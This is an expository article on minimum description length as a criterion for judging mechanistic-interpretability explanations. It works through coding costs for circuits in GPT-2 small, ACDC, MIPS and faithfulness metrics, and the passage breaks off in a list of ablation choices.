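# Minimum description length as a criterion for choosing explanations of neural network behaviour

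## Circuits, codes and the two-part description length

Minimum description length (MDL) is a principle from statistics and information theory for choosing between rival accounts of the same data. It selects the account that minimises the total number of bits needed to transmit the data, which is the number needed to state the account plus the number needed to correct its errors. Rissanen (1978) proposed it in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* as a way to fit models to time series.

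Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs, have since used the MDL principle to judge explanations of networks. An explanation here is any statement about a network from which one can reconstruct all or part of its behaviour, meaning its outputs on a stated set or distribution of inputs. By the MDL standard, a good explanation is short, and the behaviour reconstructed from it needs little correction.

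### Circuits and three ways to test them

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Attention heads move information from one position to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at a single position. Each of these components reads from the residual stream and adds its output back into it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ (leaving out a normalisation step) as

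h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ_{k=1..ℓ} (Attn_k + MLP_k),

that is, the embedded input plus everything the components have written so far. At the end the model converts the vector into logits, one score for each possible next token.

A network's computational graph represents its components as nodes and the flow of information between them as arrows. A circuit is a subgraph claimed to produce a given behaviour. The nodes can be coarse, such as whole attention heads, or finer, such as single directions in the activations.

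The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In the task, called indirect object identification, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average. Interpretability researchers still use the task, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

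A person could solve the task by finding the names, removing the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 attention heads do roughly this. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "name mover heads" copy the remaining name to the output.

Testing such a claim requires ablation, which means replacing a component's value and checking whether the behaviour changes. The simplest replacement is zero, but this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the usual average value of earlier ones. Wang and colleagues therefore used mean ablation, with averages taken over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This preserves the information that a head is passing on a name but removes which name it is. To run a circuit on its own, they mean-ablated every attention head outside it.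 They left all the MLPs in place, which is a significant concession because the model could not do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer were removed.

F(C) is the average logit difference when only circuit C runs, M is the whole model, and C∖K is the circuit with the nodes in K also ablated. The three tests are as follows.

- **Faithfulness** requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The circuit scored 0.46, so it kept 87% of the model's 3.56.
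- **Completeness** requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every subset K of the circuit. Circuit and model should stay alike when both suffer the same damage.
- **Minimality** requires that for every node v in the circuit there is some set K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Every node must matter under some condition.

The completeness test is needed because networks contain redundant components. When the researchers ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over their function. A circuit that omits these backups can be perfectly faithful but incomplete.

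Tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads found no serious incompleteness, but a greedy search for the worst case found sets K with a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Every node passed the minimality test, but the threshold was low, and some heads contributed little more than 1%. The faithfulness score compares two averages, so a circuit that overshoots on some sentences and undershoots on others can appear exact.

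The comparison with a smaller, "naïve" circuit, which leaves out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer, is more awkward. The smaller circuit came closer to the model's average performance, with a faithfulness gap of 0.1 against 0.46 for the full circuit. But it did worse on completeness under random and class-wise ablation, and about equally badly under the greedy search. These results don't settle which circuit is the better explanation, because there is no common scale for weighing the three tests against each other or against the number of heads. Newer tests have not removed the difficulty. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions of evaluation and remark that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient together; typically it accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour. MDL is attractive here because it measures size and error in the same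 unit.

### Why a code length is a probability

Description length is measured in bits, which requires a code. A code assigns a string of bits, called a codeword, to each thing the sender might want to say. MDL uses prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. If the symbols a, b and c have the codewords 0, 10 and 11, the receiver can split 01011 only into a, b, c, even without commas. If the codeword for c were 01 instead, 010 could mean either a, b or c, a.

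Short codewords are scarce. A codeword of length L claims a fraction 2^(−L) of all possible bit strings, namely those that begin with it, and no other codeword may lie inside that territory. The fractions therefore cannot add up to more than one:

Σ_z 2^(−L(z)) ≤ 1.

This is Kraft's inequality. In the example, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, the largest value the inequality allows. Conversely, for any set of whole-number lengths that satisfies the inequality, there is a prefix code with those lengths.

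Numbers that are never negative and sum to at most one behave like probabilities. Set P(z) = 2^(−L(z)) and every prefix code turns into a probability distribution, possibly one with a little mass left over. Going the other way, any distribution P yields a code with lengths

L(z) = −log₂ P(z),

rounded up to a whole bit. An event with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit and one with probability 1/1000 costs about 10. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, labels this correspondence the most important observation of the tutorial, and he drops the rounding, since for a long message coded as a whole it adds at most one bit. What matters from here on is only how long a message would be. Nobody has to send it.

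Most data cannot be compressed, because there are 2^n strings of n bits and far fewer short descriptions. Under any code, at most a fraction 2^(−k) of the strings can become more than k bits shorter. For 20 bits, that is less than one string in a million. A large saving is therefore good evidence that the data contain a real regularity, provided the sender and receiver fix the code before they see the data. If they choose it afterwards, they can easily design a code that gives the observed string the codeword 1.

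### A worked two-part code

A two-part code first states a hypothesis H and then states the data D with the hypothesis's help. The total length is

L(H) + L(D|H).

If H is a probability distribution, the second term is −log₂ P(D|H). If H is a fixed rule, the second term is a list of the places where the rule fails.

Suppose the sender and receiver both know that the data are 100 bits long. The string alternates 010101, except that positions 37 and 80 hold the wrong bit. In the agreed language, the first bit indicates whether a raw string or a rule follows. A rule is a block to repeat, and the sender gives its length and then its bits. To send a length k, the sender uses a simple code for whole numbers from Grünwald's tutorial, which consists of ⌈log₂ k⌉ zeros, a 1, and then k itself in ⌈log₂ k⌉ bits. That takes 1 bit for k = 1, 3 bits for k = 2 and 15 bits for k = 100. After the rule, the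 sender gives the number of exceptions in 7 bits and the position of each exception in another 7 bits.

| Message | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the data, given the hypothesis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw string | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| Repeat "0" | 3 | 7 + 50 × 7 = 357 | 360 |
| Repeat "01" | 6 | 7 + 2 × 7 = 21 | 27 |
| "Repeat" the whole string once | 116 | 7 | 123 |

With an exception count of zero, "repeat 01" would take only 13 bits, but the receiver would get a string that is wrong in two places. MDL excludes that message because the receiver must be able to recover the data exactly. Each error the rule makes therefore adds bits to the message, 7 in this case, whereas another method might limit the number of errors. The alternating rule would still give a shorter message than the raw string with twelve exceptions (97 bits against 101), but a longer one with thirteen.

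The hypothesis in the last row makes no mistakes, but it is longer than the raw string because it only moves the data into the first part of the message. Grünwald makes the same point with curves. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass through any n points, but it will usually predict the next point badly. A straight line may miss the pattern altogether. The sum of the two lengths tends to be smallest for a curve between these extremes.

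These totals depend on the agreed language, and this problem grows when the hypotheses are about neural networks. Even in the toy case, the list above needs 14 bits to name the two exceptions, while a code that numbers the 4,950 possible pairs of positions would need 13.

### The ideal that nobody can compute

The obvious way to avoid an arbitrary language is to choose the most expressive kind, a general-purpose programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then halts. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin arrived at this idea independently in the 1960s. They also proved that switching from one general-purpose language to another changes the complexity of any string by at most a constant that does not depend on the string, a result known as the invariance theorem.

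Kolmogorov complexity has two defects as a working tool, both of which Grünwald describes. It is uncomputable, because no program can take an arbitrary string and return the shortest program for it. The constant in the invariance theorem may also be large compared with the data, so for a short string the result can depend entirely on the choice of language.

Rissanen's principle is the computable substitute. He asked how many digits it takes to write down an observed time series, given a model and its parameters, and picked the model that minimizes this number. This determines both how many parameters to use and what their values should be. Practical MDL in general restricts the description language enough that one can find the shortest description in it, for instance by allowing only polynomials. Some real regularities will go unnoticed because the restricted language cannot express them.

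Grünwald calls the two-part version "crude". When a hypothesis assigns probabilities to the data, those probabilities determine the code for L(D|H). Nothing comparable determines the code for L(H), so the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another. Later work, which he calls refined MDL, avoids this problem by coding the data with a whole family of hypotheses at once, so the message no longer contains any single hypothesis. This suits a statistician choosing between families of curves, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to know how a network works, because the hypothesis is the part they hoped to read. The two-part version is therefore better suited to explanations, even though L(H) depends on the choice of code.

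Grünwald defends the preference for short hypotheses as a strategy for learning from limited data, not as a claim that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. The strategy can be useful even when the source of the data is very complicated.

### Training a network and explaining one

MDL was applied to neural networks before it was used in interpretability, and the two uses are easy to confuse. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) describes a sender who sees both the inputs and the correct outputs of a training set, and a receiver who sees only the inputs. The sender trains a network, then sends its weights and the difference between its output and the correct output for each case. The receiver runs the network and adds these differences to recover the correct outputs exactly. If both parts of the message use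 a Gaussian code of fixed width, the total length is, up to constants, the squared error plus a multiple of the sum of the squared weights. The second term is ordinary weight decay, a penalty on large weights that people were already using to keep networks from overfitting.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, trained small recurrent networks on artificial languages and penalized each network by the number of bits needed to encode it, with every weight written as a fraction. They started from networks that already solved the task perfectly, so the experiment mostly tests whether an objective preserves a correct solution. On strings of balanced parentheses, the MDL objective ended within 0.1% of the best possible test score, while the usual penalties on the absolute or squared size of the weights ended 7.5% and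 10.7% worse than the best possible score. On a harder language with two kinds of bracket, MDL shrank the network from 579 bits to 327 but made the test score 2% worse. The experiments required a genetic algorithm because the encoding length has no gradient to follow.

In all of this, the network is the hypothesis and the data come from outside it. Interpretability starts after training, when the network is fixed and the question is which statement about it to accept.

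The difference shows up wherever the network makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that if an extra sentence mentions Mary a second time, GPT-2 small ranks John above Mary in 23% of cases. Hinton and van Camp's sender would treat those cases as the network's errors and use extra bits to correct them. Someone explaining GPT-2 small has to explain those cases too. An account on which the model always prefers "Mary" would mispredict the model in those cases, even though "Mary" is the correct answer in English, and the bits needed to correct it would count towards the explanation's total description length.

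The sender-receiver picture carries over with the roles changed. The sender has the trained network, and the receiver has the inputs and the agreed language. The sender states an explanation E, the receiver uses it to work out what the network should do on each input, and the sender then supplies the corrections that turn those outputs into the network's own. If B is the network's behaviour on the stated inputs, the quantity to minimise is

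L(E) + L(B|E).

The network's behaviour has taken the place of the data, and the explanation has taken the place of the hypothesis.

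## How many bits it takes to state a circuit

For a circuit, the first term of the total, L(E), is the number of bits needed to name the pieces of the network that belong to the circuit and describe what they do. Researchers usually report a circuit's size as a number of edges or nodes, which reflects only the bits that name the pieces.

### Naming the edges

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search for circuits. It starts with the whole computational graph and works backwards from the output, trying to remove each node's incoming edges one at a time. Removing an edge means replacing its activation from the original prompt with the activation from a corrupted prompt, which lacks the information the behaviour depends on. If the removal worsens the chosen performance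 measure by less than a threshold, the edge stays out. The edges that remain after the last node form the circuit.

One of their test behaviours was the "Greater-Than" task. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in the model. All 68 are among the 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction of a circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand.

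The simplest code for naming these 68 edges uses one bit for each edge of the graph, 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) counts the possible subgraphs of a tiny network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output. The network has 336 edges and therefore 2^336 possible subgraphs, so this code takes 336 bits for any circuit in it. For GPT-2 small it would take about 32,000 bits, whether the circuit had 68 edges or 16,000.

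A better code first states the number of edges, k, and then says which subset of that size is meant. With M edges in the graph there are

(M choose k) = M! / (k! (M − k)!)

such subsets, and singling out one of them takes log₂ (M choose k) bits. For M = 32,000 and k = 68 this comes to 697 bits, or about 10 bits per edge. Stating k takes another 15 bits, since it can be any whole number from 0 to 32,000.

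The graph has exactly 32,923 edges. When layer ℓ begins (numbering the layers from 0), 1 + 13ℓ components have written to the residual stream: the embedding, plus 12 heads and one MLP for each earlier layer. These counts sum to 870 over the 12 layers. Conmy and colleagues gave every head separate inputs for its query, key and value, the three vectors that determine where the head attends and what it copies. Each layer therefore has 36 attention inputs, which gives 36 × 870 = 31,320 edges. The remaining edges lead into the MLPs (1,014), into the output (157), and from each query, key and value to its own head (432). With the exact figure, stating the 68 edges takes 700 bits instead of 697.

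The count depends on how finely one draws the graph. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) gives each layer's attention a single input and so gets 870 + 1,014 + 157 = 2,041 edges for the same model. Naming 68 edges in that graph takes only 426 bits, but each edge into an attention layer now stands for 36 of the finer ones, so the description gives less detail about each part.

### Why the names are not enough

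If L(E) consisted only of the names, MDL would always favour the whole network. There is only one way to select all M edges, so (M choose M) = 1 and its logarithm is zero. The whole network also reproduces its own behaviour perfectly, so it needs no corrections. Its total is therefore just the 15 bits for k, and no smaller circuit can have a lower total.

This absurd result arises because the code assumes the receiver already has the weights. A list of edges is only useful with them, and someone who has them all can run the network without any explanation.

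The subset code takes no bits to include every part, whereas counting parts without naming them fails in the opposite direction, by favouring a few very large parts. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a circuit as a causal graph with m components whose output matches the network's on a task. Under this definition a circuit exists for every m, including m = 1, where the single component can be the whole network.

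The remedy for both problems is to charge for what each retained part does:

L(E) = log₂ (M choose k) + k·c,

where c is the number of bits needed to state one part's function. (The bits for k are few enough to leave out.) The table shows the effect for M = 32,000 and c = 20, which is enough to pick one function from an agreed list of about a million.

| Edges kept | Bits for the names | Names plus functions, at c = 20 |
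|---|---|---|
| 68 | 697 | 2,057 |
| 16,000 | 31,992 | 351,992 |
| 31,932 | 697 | 639,337 |
| 32,000 | 0 | 640,000 |

The second column is symmetrical, because naming the 68 edges to keep takes as many bits as naming 68 to leave out. In the third column the whole network has become the most expensive option. Adding one more part to a circuit of k parts costs

c + log₂ ((M − k)/(k + 1))

bits, which for the 69th edge of the Greater-Than circuit is c + 8.9. This is the number of bits that the extra edge must save in corrections to be worth including.

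The formula makes the simplifying assumption that every part takes the same number of bits to describe. In ACDC's graph, the weights belong to the nodes, and an edge only indicates that one component reads another's output. Counting a fixed number of bits per edge therefore roughly spreads the bits needed to describe a node over its connections. If the parts are attention heads, c is the number of bits needed to describe one head.

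### What one part costs

If the receiver knows the architecture but not the weights, the sender can convey what a head does by transmitting its weights. A head in GPT-2 small has four matrices (query, key, value and output), each with 768 × 64 entries, for a total of 196,608 weights. At 8 bits each, that is about 1.6 million bits, more than 2,000 times the number needed to name all 68 edges of the Greater-Than circuit.

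By the same calculation, the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit that Wang and colleagues found come to 41 million bits. But the researchers also left all 12 MLPs running, which the circuit doesn't describe, and each MLP has 24 times as many weights as a head. Including the MLPs would add 453 million bits, 11 times as many as the heads take.

These figures depend on the precision of the weights, and 8 bits is only a convenient choice. Dropping one bit per weight saves 196,608 bits per head but makes the reconstructed outputs less accurate, which lengthens the corrections. The sender should keep dropping bits until dropping another would lengthen the corrections by more than it shortens the description of the weights. Eight bits may well be too many. According to *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity*, networks lose little accuracy when engineers round the weights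 to fewer values and give the most common values the shortest codewords.

Some of the bits also describe differences in the weights that don't affect what the head computes. A head's attention pattern depends on its query and key matrices only through their product, so it stays the same if one is transformed by any invertible 64 × 64 matrix and the other is adjusted to cancel the change. The value and output matrices have the same freedom. A good code would not use bits on these choices, but this would save only 8,192 of the head's 196,608 numbers, or about 4%.

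Describing the heads' functions by role takes far fewer bits than giving their weights. Suppose the sender and receiver have agreed on eight kinds of head, including "name mover", so that c = 3. Identifying 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads takes 95 bits and giving their roles takes 78, for a total of 173 bits. Giving the weights of the same heads takes 41 million bits.

The receiver has to compute outputs from this message, but "copies the remaining name" does not specify how much a head should raise the name's logit. Either the agreed language already defines each role exactly, or the sender has to supply a definition, or the corrections have to make up for the vagueness. The sender needs to state each definition only once, so a reused definition takes fewer bits per use. Liao (2024) reports in *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that when he penalised complexity in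 neural circuitry, tied weights and duplicated circuits emerged without further prompting. For circuits like these, k·c overestimates the number of bits needed, since one definition serves several parts.

The receiver also needs to know what to substitute for the parts the circuit leaves out. With zero ablation, this takes no extra bits. With mean ablation, the sender has to transmit the averages. If one average per component were enough, the sender could add up the averages of the ablated heads in each layer and send one vector of 768 numbers per layer, or about 74,000 bits in all. Wang and colleagues took separate averages for different sentence patterns, which would multiply that total.

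ACDC's usual method needs much more information. Conmy and colleagues ran the complete, unmodified network on each corrupted prompt and stored the activations to use as replacement values. A receiver without the full set of weights cannot do this, so the sender would have to transmit the stored activations for every prompt. A 68-edge circuit tested this way is therefore a short message only if the receiver already has the rest of the network.

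The choice of replacement values also affects which circuit the search returns. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC twice with the same threshold on a small four-layer transformer that completes Python docstrings (the comments that describe a function). ACDC kept 98 of 1,377 edges when the replacements were activations from corrupted prompts, and 177 when they were zeros. Naming the kept edges takes 505 bits in the first case and 757 in the second, and the circuit found with zeros was also less faithful. But on two tiny transformers that implement known programs, ACDC recovered the correct circuit perfectly with zeros and did poorly with corrupted activations. Zeros take few bits to transmit, but they don't reliably lead to the shorter or the more accurate circuit.

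### Replacing the circuit with a program

A sender can avoid transmitting weights by sending a program that computes what the network computes. M and k then disappear from the formula, and L(E) is the length of the program in an agreed programming language.

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) automated this for small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a hidden state from one item to the next. Its system, MIPS, first searches for the smallest network that solves a task with 100% test accuracy. It then simplifies the weights with transformations that leave the behaviour unchanged, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. If the hidden states that occur in practice form tight clusters or a regular lattice, MIPS relabels them as bits or integers, which turns the network into a lookup table. Finally, it searches for the simplest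 formula that reproduces the table and inserts that formula into a Python loop.

For adding two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. There are 4! = 24 ways to assign the clusters to these combinations, and MIPS tried them all and kept the one that gave the shortest program. That program adds the two digits and the carry, writes down one digit and carries the other, which is the method children learn at school, applied to binary digits. It has about 150 characters, not counting line breaks and indentation. At 8 bits per character that is 1,200 bits, the same as 150 weights at 8 bits each. Trying every assignment quickly becomes infeasible with more hidden bits, because four hidden bits allow 16!, or about 21 trillion.

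The simplification step in MIPS shows why length matters when two programs are equally accurate. Without simplification, MIPS turned a network that adds up the last five numbers into a program full of constants such as 472 and 483, which repeatedly added and subtracted its variables. With simplification, it produced a program that passes each number along a row of five variables and sums them. Both programs give the same outputs, so the second is better only because it is shorter.

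MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, given only examples and three attempts per task, solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Thirteen of the 32 tasks MIPS solved consist of recalling a recent number or adding numbers up. MIPS solved addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and running sums modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8.

The 52% success rate also comes from a favourable selection of tasks. Michaud and colleagues discarded every task on which training had failed to reach 100% accuracy, so each remaining network's outputs matched the correct answers on the test data. Any program that solved the task therefore also described the network's behaviour on that data. As a result, the benchmark does not test whether MIPS can describe a network that makes mistakes.

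Two kinds of failure were common. Some networks stored information in continuous quantities, which a table of integers cannot capture. In others, noise put the wrong integer into a few entries of the lookup table, and the search for an exact formula failed, even though a person could see the formula in the table. A two-part code could list those entries as exceptions.

If the explanation is a program, the receiver needs neither the weights nor any ablation values, but the program's length does not guarantee that its steps are the network's steps. MIPS keeps some connection to the network's steps because it takes its variables from clusters in the hidden state. But a programmer who wrote the same binary adder without looking at the network would get the same L(E).

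### When counting parts is good enough

Most researchers count edges, nodes or nonzero weights instead of computing any of these lengths. Conmy and colleagues, for example, plot the number of edges against the circuit's error. For the code above, such a count ranks circuits in the same order as their code lengths under three fairly mild conditions: the circuits come from the same graph, all parts have the same c, and k stays below about M/(1 + 2^(−c)). Above that limit, adding a part saves more bits on names than it adds for the part's function. At c = 3 the limit is 89% of the graph, and at c = 15 or more a 32,000-edge graph has no limit. Real circuits are far smaller, so the third condition hardly ever matters.

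The condition that every edge takes the same number of bits to describe usually fails. An edge count treats an attention head and an MLP alike, although the MLP has 24 times as many weights. Senthil Kumar acknowledges that his measure leaves out the computation inside each retained component. The count works much better when every edge is a single weight, because c, the number of bits per edge, is then just the precision of that weight.

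*MINAR* (2026) gives an example of this kind, a small network that finds shortest paths in a graph with the Bellman–Ford algorithm. The network's computational graph has 18,240 edges between individual neurons, and most of the search methods tested recovered the 10-weight circuit predicted by theory. The circuit matched the full network's performance, and removing it raised the error from below 0.1 to more than 21,000. At 8 bits per value, the circuit takes 120 bits to identify the 10 weights and 80 bits to give their values, compared with about 146,000 bits for the values of all 18,240 weights. The same kind of count is possible in a language model if it is a weight-sparse transformer, in which training leaves most weights at zero.

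Which of two circuits is smaller can also depend on whether they are described by their nodes or their edges. Earlier researchers had identified 8 of the 32 heads in the docstring model as the circuit. Conmy and colleagues evaluated two versions of it, one that kept all 464 of those heads' connections and one that kept only the 37 that seemed important. Naming the edges takes 1,264 bits for the first version and 242 for the second. But the sender can also describe the first version by naming the 8 heads, which takes 23 bits, and adding that all their connections count. Counting only the bits for names, the first version then has the shorter description.

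The choice of unit also affects comparisons between search methods. Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two methods that select nodes, and for those they counted every edge between the selected nodes. In one of the tests, ACDC did slightly better above 20 edges, but some of that lead may come from counting edges. Edge counts would be the fairer measure if each additional edge gave the receiver more to learn.

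Even with a fixed unit, "minimal" can mean different things. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes a locally minimal circuit, which no longer meets a given standard if any single part is removed, from a cardinally minimal one, which has the fewest parts of any circuit that meets the standard. The two differ when parts cancel out. If two components add opposite amounts to the output, removing either one ruins the result but removing both changes nothing, so a search that tests one part at a time will keep the pair. Only the cardinally minimal circuit is sure to be the shortest under the code, and only if all parts take the same number of bits to state.

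If the goal is to describe a computation, even a precise count of weights measures the wrong thing. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own method, which looks for short descriptions of the weights that matter on each input. The ultimate goal is a short description of the steps from input to output, and the paper calls the length of the weights' description "merely a proxy measure" for that.

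### Whether the network explains itself

A network's weights are an explanation of its behaviour by the definition used so far, since anyone who has them can reconstruct that behaviour exactly. GPT-2 small has 124 million weights, so this explanation is about a billion bits long at 8 bits per weight. It needs practically no additional bits to correct errors.

The network's output on one prompt is a list of probabilities for 50,257 tokens, or about 400,000 bits at 8 bits per probability. For a narrow task with fewer than about 2,500 prompts, a table of the outputs is therefore shorter than the billion-bit network. On a broad range of text, the table soon becomes longer than the network, because it grows with each prompt while the network stays the same size. An explanation of everything the network does may not be much shorter than the network. If the trained weights contain little redundancy,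 the counting argument against general compression applies to them too, and a complete explanation of a very large model would also be very large.

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether a network counts as an explanation of its own behaviour. Some accept it as a perfectly accurate description whose only fault, as a mathematical description, is its length. Others say it explains nothing, because an explanation should describe what the network does across a dataset, including which parts are active on which inputs, and all of that still has to be worked out from the weights. On this view, an explanation can be longer than the network and still be a compression if it is shorter than a full record of the network's activity on the data. But the length of that record depends on how "part" and "active" are defined.

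The sceptics also argue that if an explanation may make some errors in exchange for being shorter, one could train a smaller network to imitate the first and offer that as the explanation. It would have a low L(E) and might need few corrections. Those who want a record of the internal activity reply that the smaller network would need explaining just as much. But L(E) + L(B|E) does not rule it out, because B is only the outputs. To exclude it, the sender and receiver have to agree on a language that can refer only to parts of the original network, as the subset code does.

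## How many bits it takes to correct a circuit's errors

The second term of the total, L(B|E), is the number of bits the sender needs to correct the circuit's outputs to match the network's. How to count them depends on whether B records the network's top answer to each prompt, its probabilities, or its internal activations.

### Listing the wrong answers

If B is one answer per prompt, the sender only has to list the prompts on which the circuit and the network disagree, and give the network's answer to each. Gao, Li and Vitányi, in *Applying MDL to Learning Best Model Granularity*, use the same idea for handwriting recognition, where the error length is the combined length of all the data that the model fails to describe. With N prompts, e errors and V possible answers, the list takes

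log₂ (N choose e) + e·log₂(V − 1)

bits. The last factor has V − 1 because the receiver already knows that the circuit's own answer is wrong.

Suppose a circuit gets 50 of 1,000 prompts wrong, and the answer can be any of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. Identifying the 50 prompts takes 282 bits and supplying their answers takes 781, for a total of about 1,060 bits, plus another 10 to state the number of errors. Without a circuit, the sender would have to list all 1,000 answers at 15.6 bits each, or about 15,600 bits.

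Fixing one of the 50 errors saves about 20 bits. Adding a 69th edge to the Greater-Than circuit took c + 8.9 bits, or about 29 at c = 20, so an edge like that would have to fix two answers in 1,000 to be worth including. Errors take fewer bits to correct when there are fewer possible answers. If the network only chooses between two names, the receiver can work out the right one, and the 50 corrections take only the 282 bits for their positions.

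An exception list doesn't record how confident the network was. If the network gives "Mary" a probability of 99% and the circuit gives it 51%, their top answers match, so the sender corrects nothing.

### Coding probabilities

To take confidence into account, let p(y|x) be the probability that the network assigns to token y after prompt x, and q(y|x) the probability that the circuit assigns to it. The sender draws one token from p for each prompt and transmits it with the code based on q, which the receiver can construct by running the circuit. Token y then takes −log₂ q(y|x) bits, and the average over the network's outputs is

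−Σ_y p(y|x) log₂ q(y|x) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The left-hand side is the cross-entropy. H(p), the entropy, is the average number of bits the sender would need if the receiver knew p itself. The rest is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y|x) log₂ [p(y|x)/q(y|x)],

which is the number of extra bits per output that result from using the circuit's probabilities in place of the network's. Since the entropy is the same for every circuit, cross-entropy and KL divergence always rank circuits in the same order. Practical codes come very close to these lengths. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) proves that with arithmetic coding, which encodes a whole message as one number, the average exceeds the sum on the right by at most 2 bits for the entire message.

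The right quantity is KL(p‖q), because an explanation has to recover the network's outputs. KL(q‖p) would measure the overhead of sending the circuit's outputs with the network's code, as *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) explains for the similar case of a text generator and its data. KL(p‖q) is very large if the circuit almost rules out a token the network often produces, and infinite if the circuit gives that token a probability of zero, because the token then has no codeword.

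Here the behaviour consists of one sampled token per prompt. If the sender had to transmit ten samples per prompt, the total KL term would be ten times as large and L(E) would stay the same. The number of samples, like the number of prompts, therefore affects how much weight a circuit's errors have relative to its size.

### From squared error to bits

When an explanation reconstructs activations, researchers usually measure its squared error, which has no fixed value in bits. An activation is a real number, so sending it exactly could take infinitely many digits. The sender and receiver first have to agree on a precision δ and on a probability distribution for the residual r, the difference between the true activation and the reconstructed one. With a Gaussian distribution of standard deviation σ, and δ much smaller than σ, the residual takes about

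r²/(2σ² ln 2) + log₂(σ√(2π)/δ)

bits. Only the first term depends on the error, and its size depends on σ. An error of 2 adds 2.9 bits if σ = 1, but 11.5 bits if σ = 0.5.

The sender can also fit σ to the errors and transmit it. Correcting each number then takes an average of log₂ σ bits plus a constant, so halving the typical error saves one bit per number, whether the error falls from 2 to 1 or from 0.02 to 0.01. For one residual-stream vector in GPT-2 small, the saving is 768 bits. The same squared error can therefore correspond to quite different numbers of bits.

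A third option is to set a tolerance and require the reconstruction to stay within it. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) does this, and its possible error measures include squared distance and KL divergence. Plain squared error also counts a mistake in a direction that no later layer uses as heavily as one that changes the answer, and none of these choices fixes that.

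### Scores that are not code lengths

Papers on circuits often report the logit difference, or the percentage of it that a circuit recovers, but neither is a code length. In the invented example below, the network gives "Mary" a probability of 90% and "John" 10% on every prompt. The uneven circuit gives the two names equal probability on half the prompts and favours "Mary" by 81 to 1 on the other half.

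| | Probability of "Mary" | Average logit difference | Percentage recovered | Extra bits for 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 90% | 2.20 | 100% | 0 |
| Cautious circuit | 80% | 1.39 | 63% | 53 |
| Overconfident circuit | 99% | 4.60 | 209% | 208 |
| Uneven circuit | 50% or 98.8% | 2.20 | 100% | 357 |

The cautious circuit has the lowest percentage and needs the fewest corrections. The overconfident circuit scores 209% because its output favours the right name more strongly than the network's does, so it is better at the task but describes the network less accurately. The uneven circuit scores 100% only because its errors cancel out in the average, and it needs the most corrections.

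Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, tried to bring order to these scores. If m is the logit difference, N the network, C the circuit and ∅ the network with everything ablated, they define faithfulness as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Mueller and colleagues evaluate f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and derive two scores from the curve. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so overshooting improves it. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, so overshooting and undershooting both make it worse. They recommend CMD for explaining the full algorithm behind a behaviour, including undesirable behaviour. For the same reason, CMD suits MDL better than CPR does, but it is not measured in bits. It also averages over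 circuit sizes, so it measures the quality of a search method rather than of a particular circuit.

The 2025 paper *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* objects that CMD gives a worse score to a method that correctly identifies components working against the right answer, because including them in the circuit lowers f. In terms of code length, though, the penalty is justified. If a small circuit contains those components but lacks the ones that balance them in the full network, its outputs are wrong and the sender has to correct them.

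### How the ablation changes the score

Even a true code length such as the KL divergence does not belong to a circuit alone, because the circuit's outputs depend on what replaces the parts left out. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit:

- how finely to divide the network;
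- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths;
- what replacement values to use;
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some;
- whether to remove the original signal or restore it in a corrupted run;
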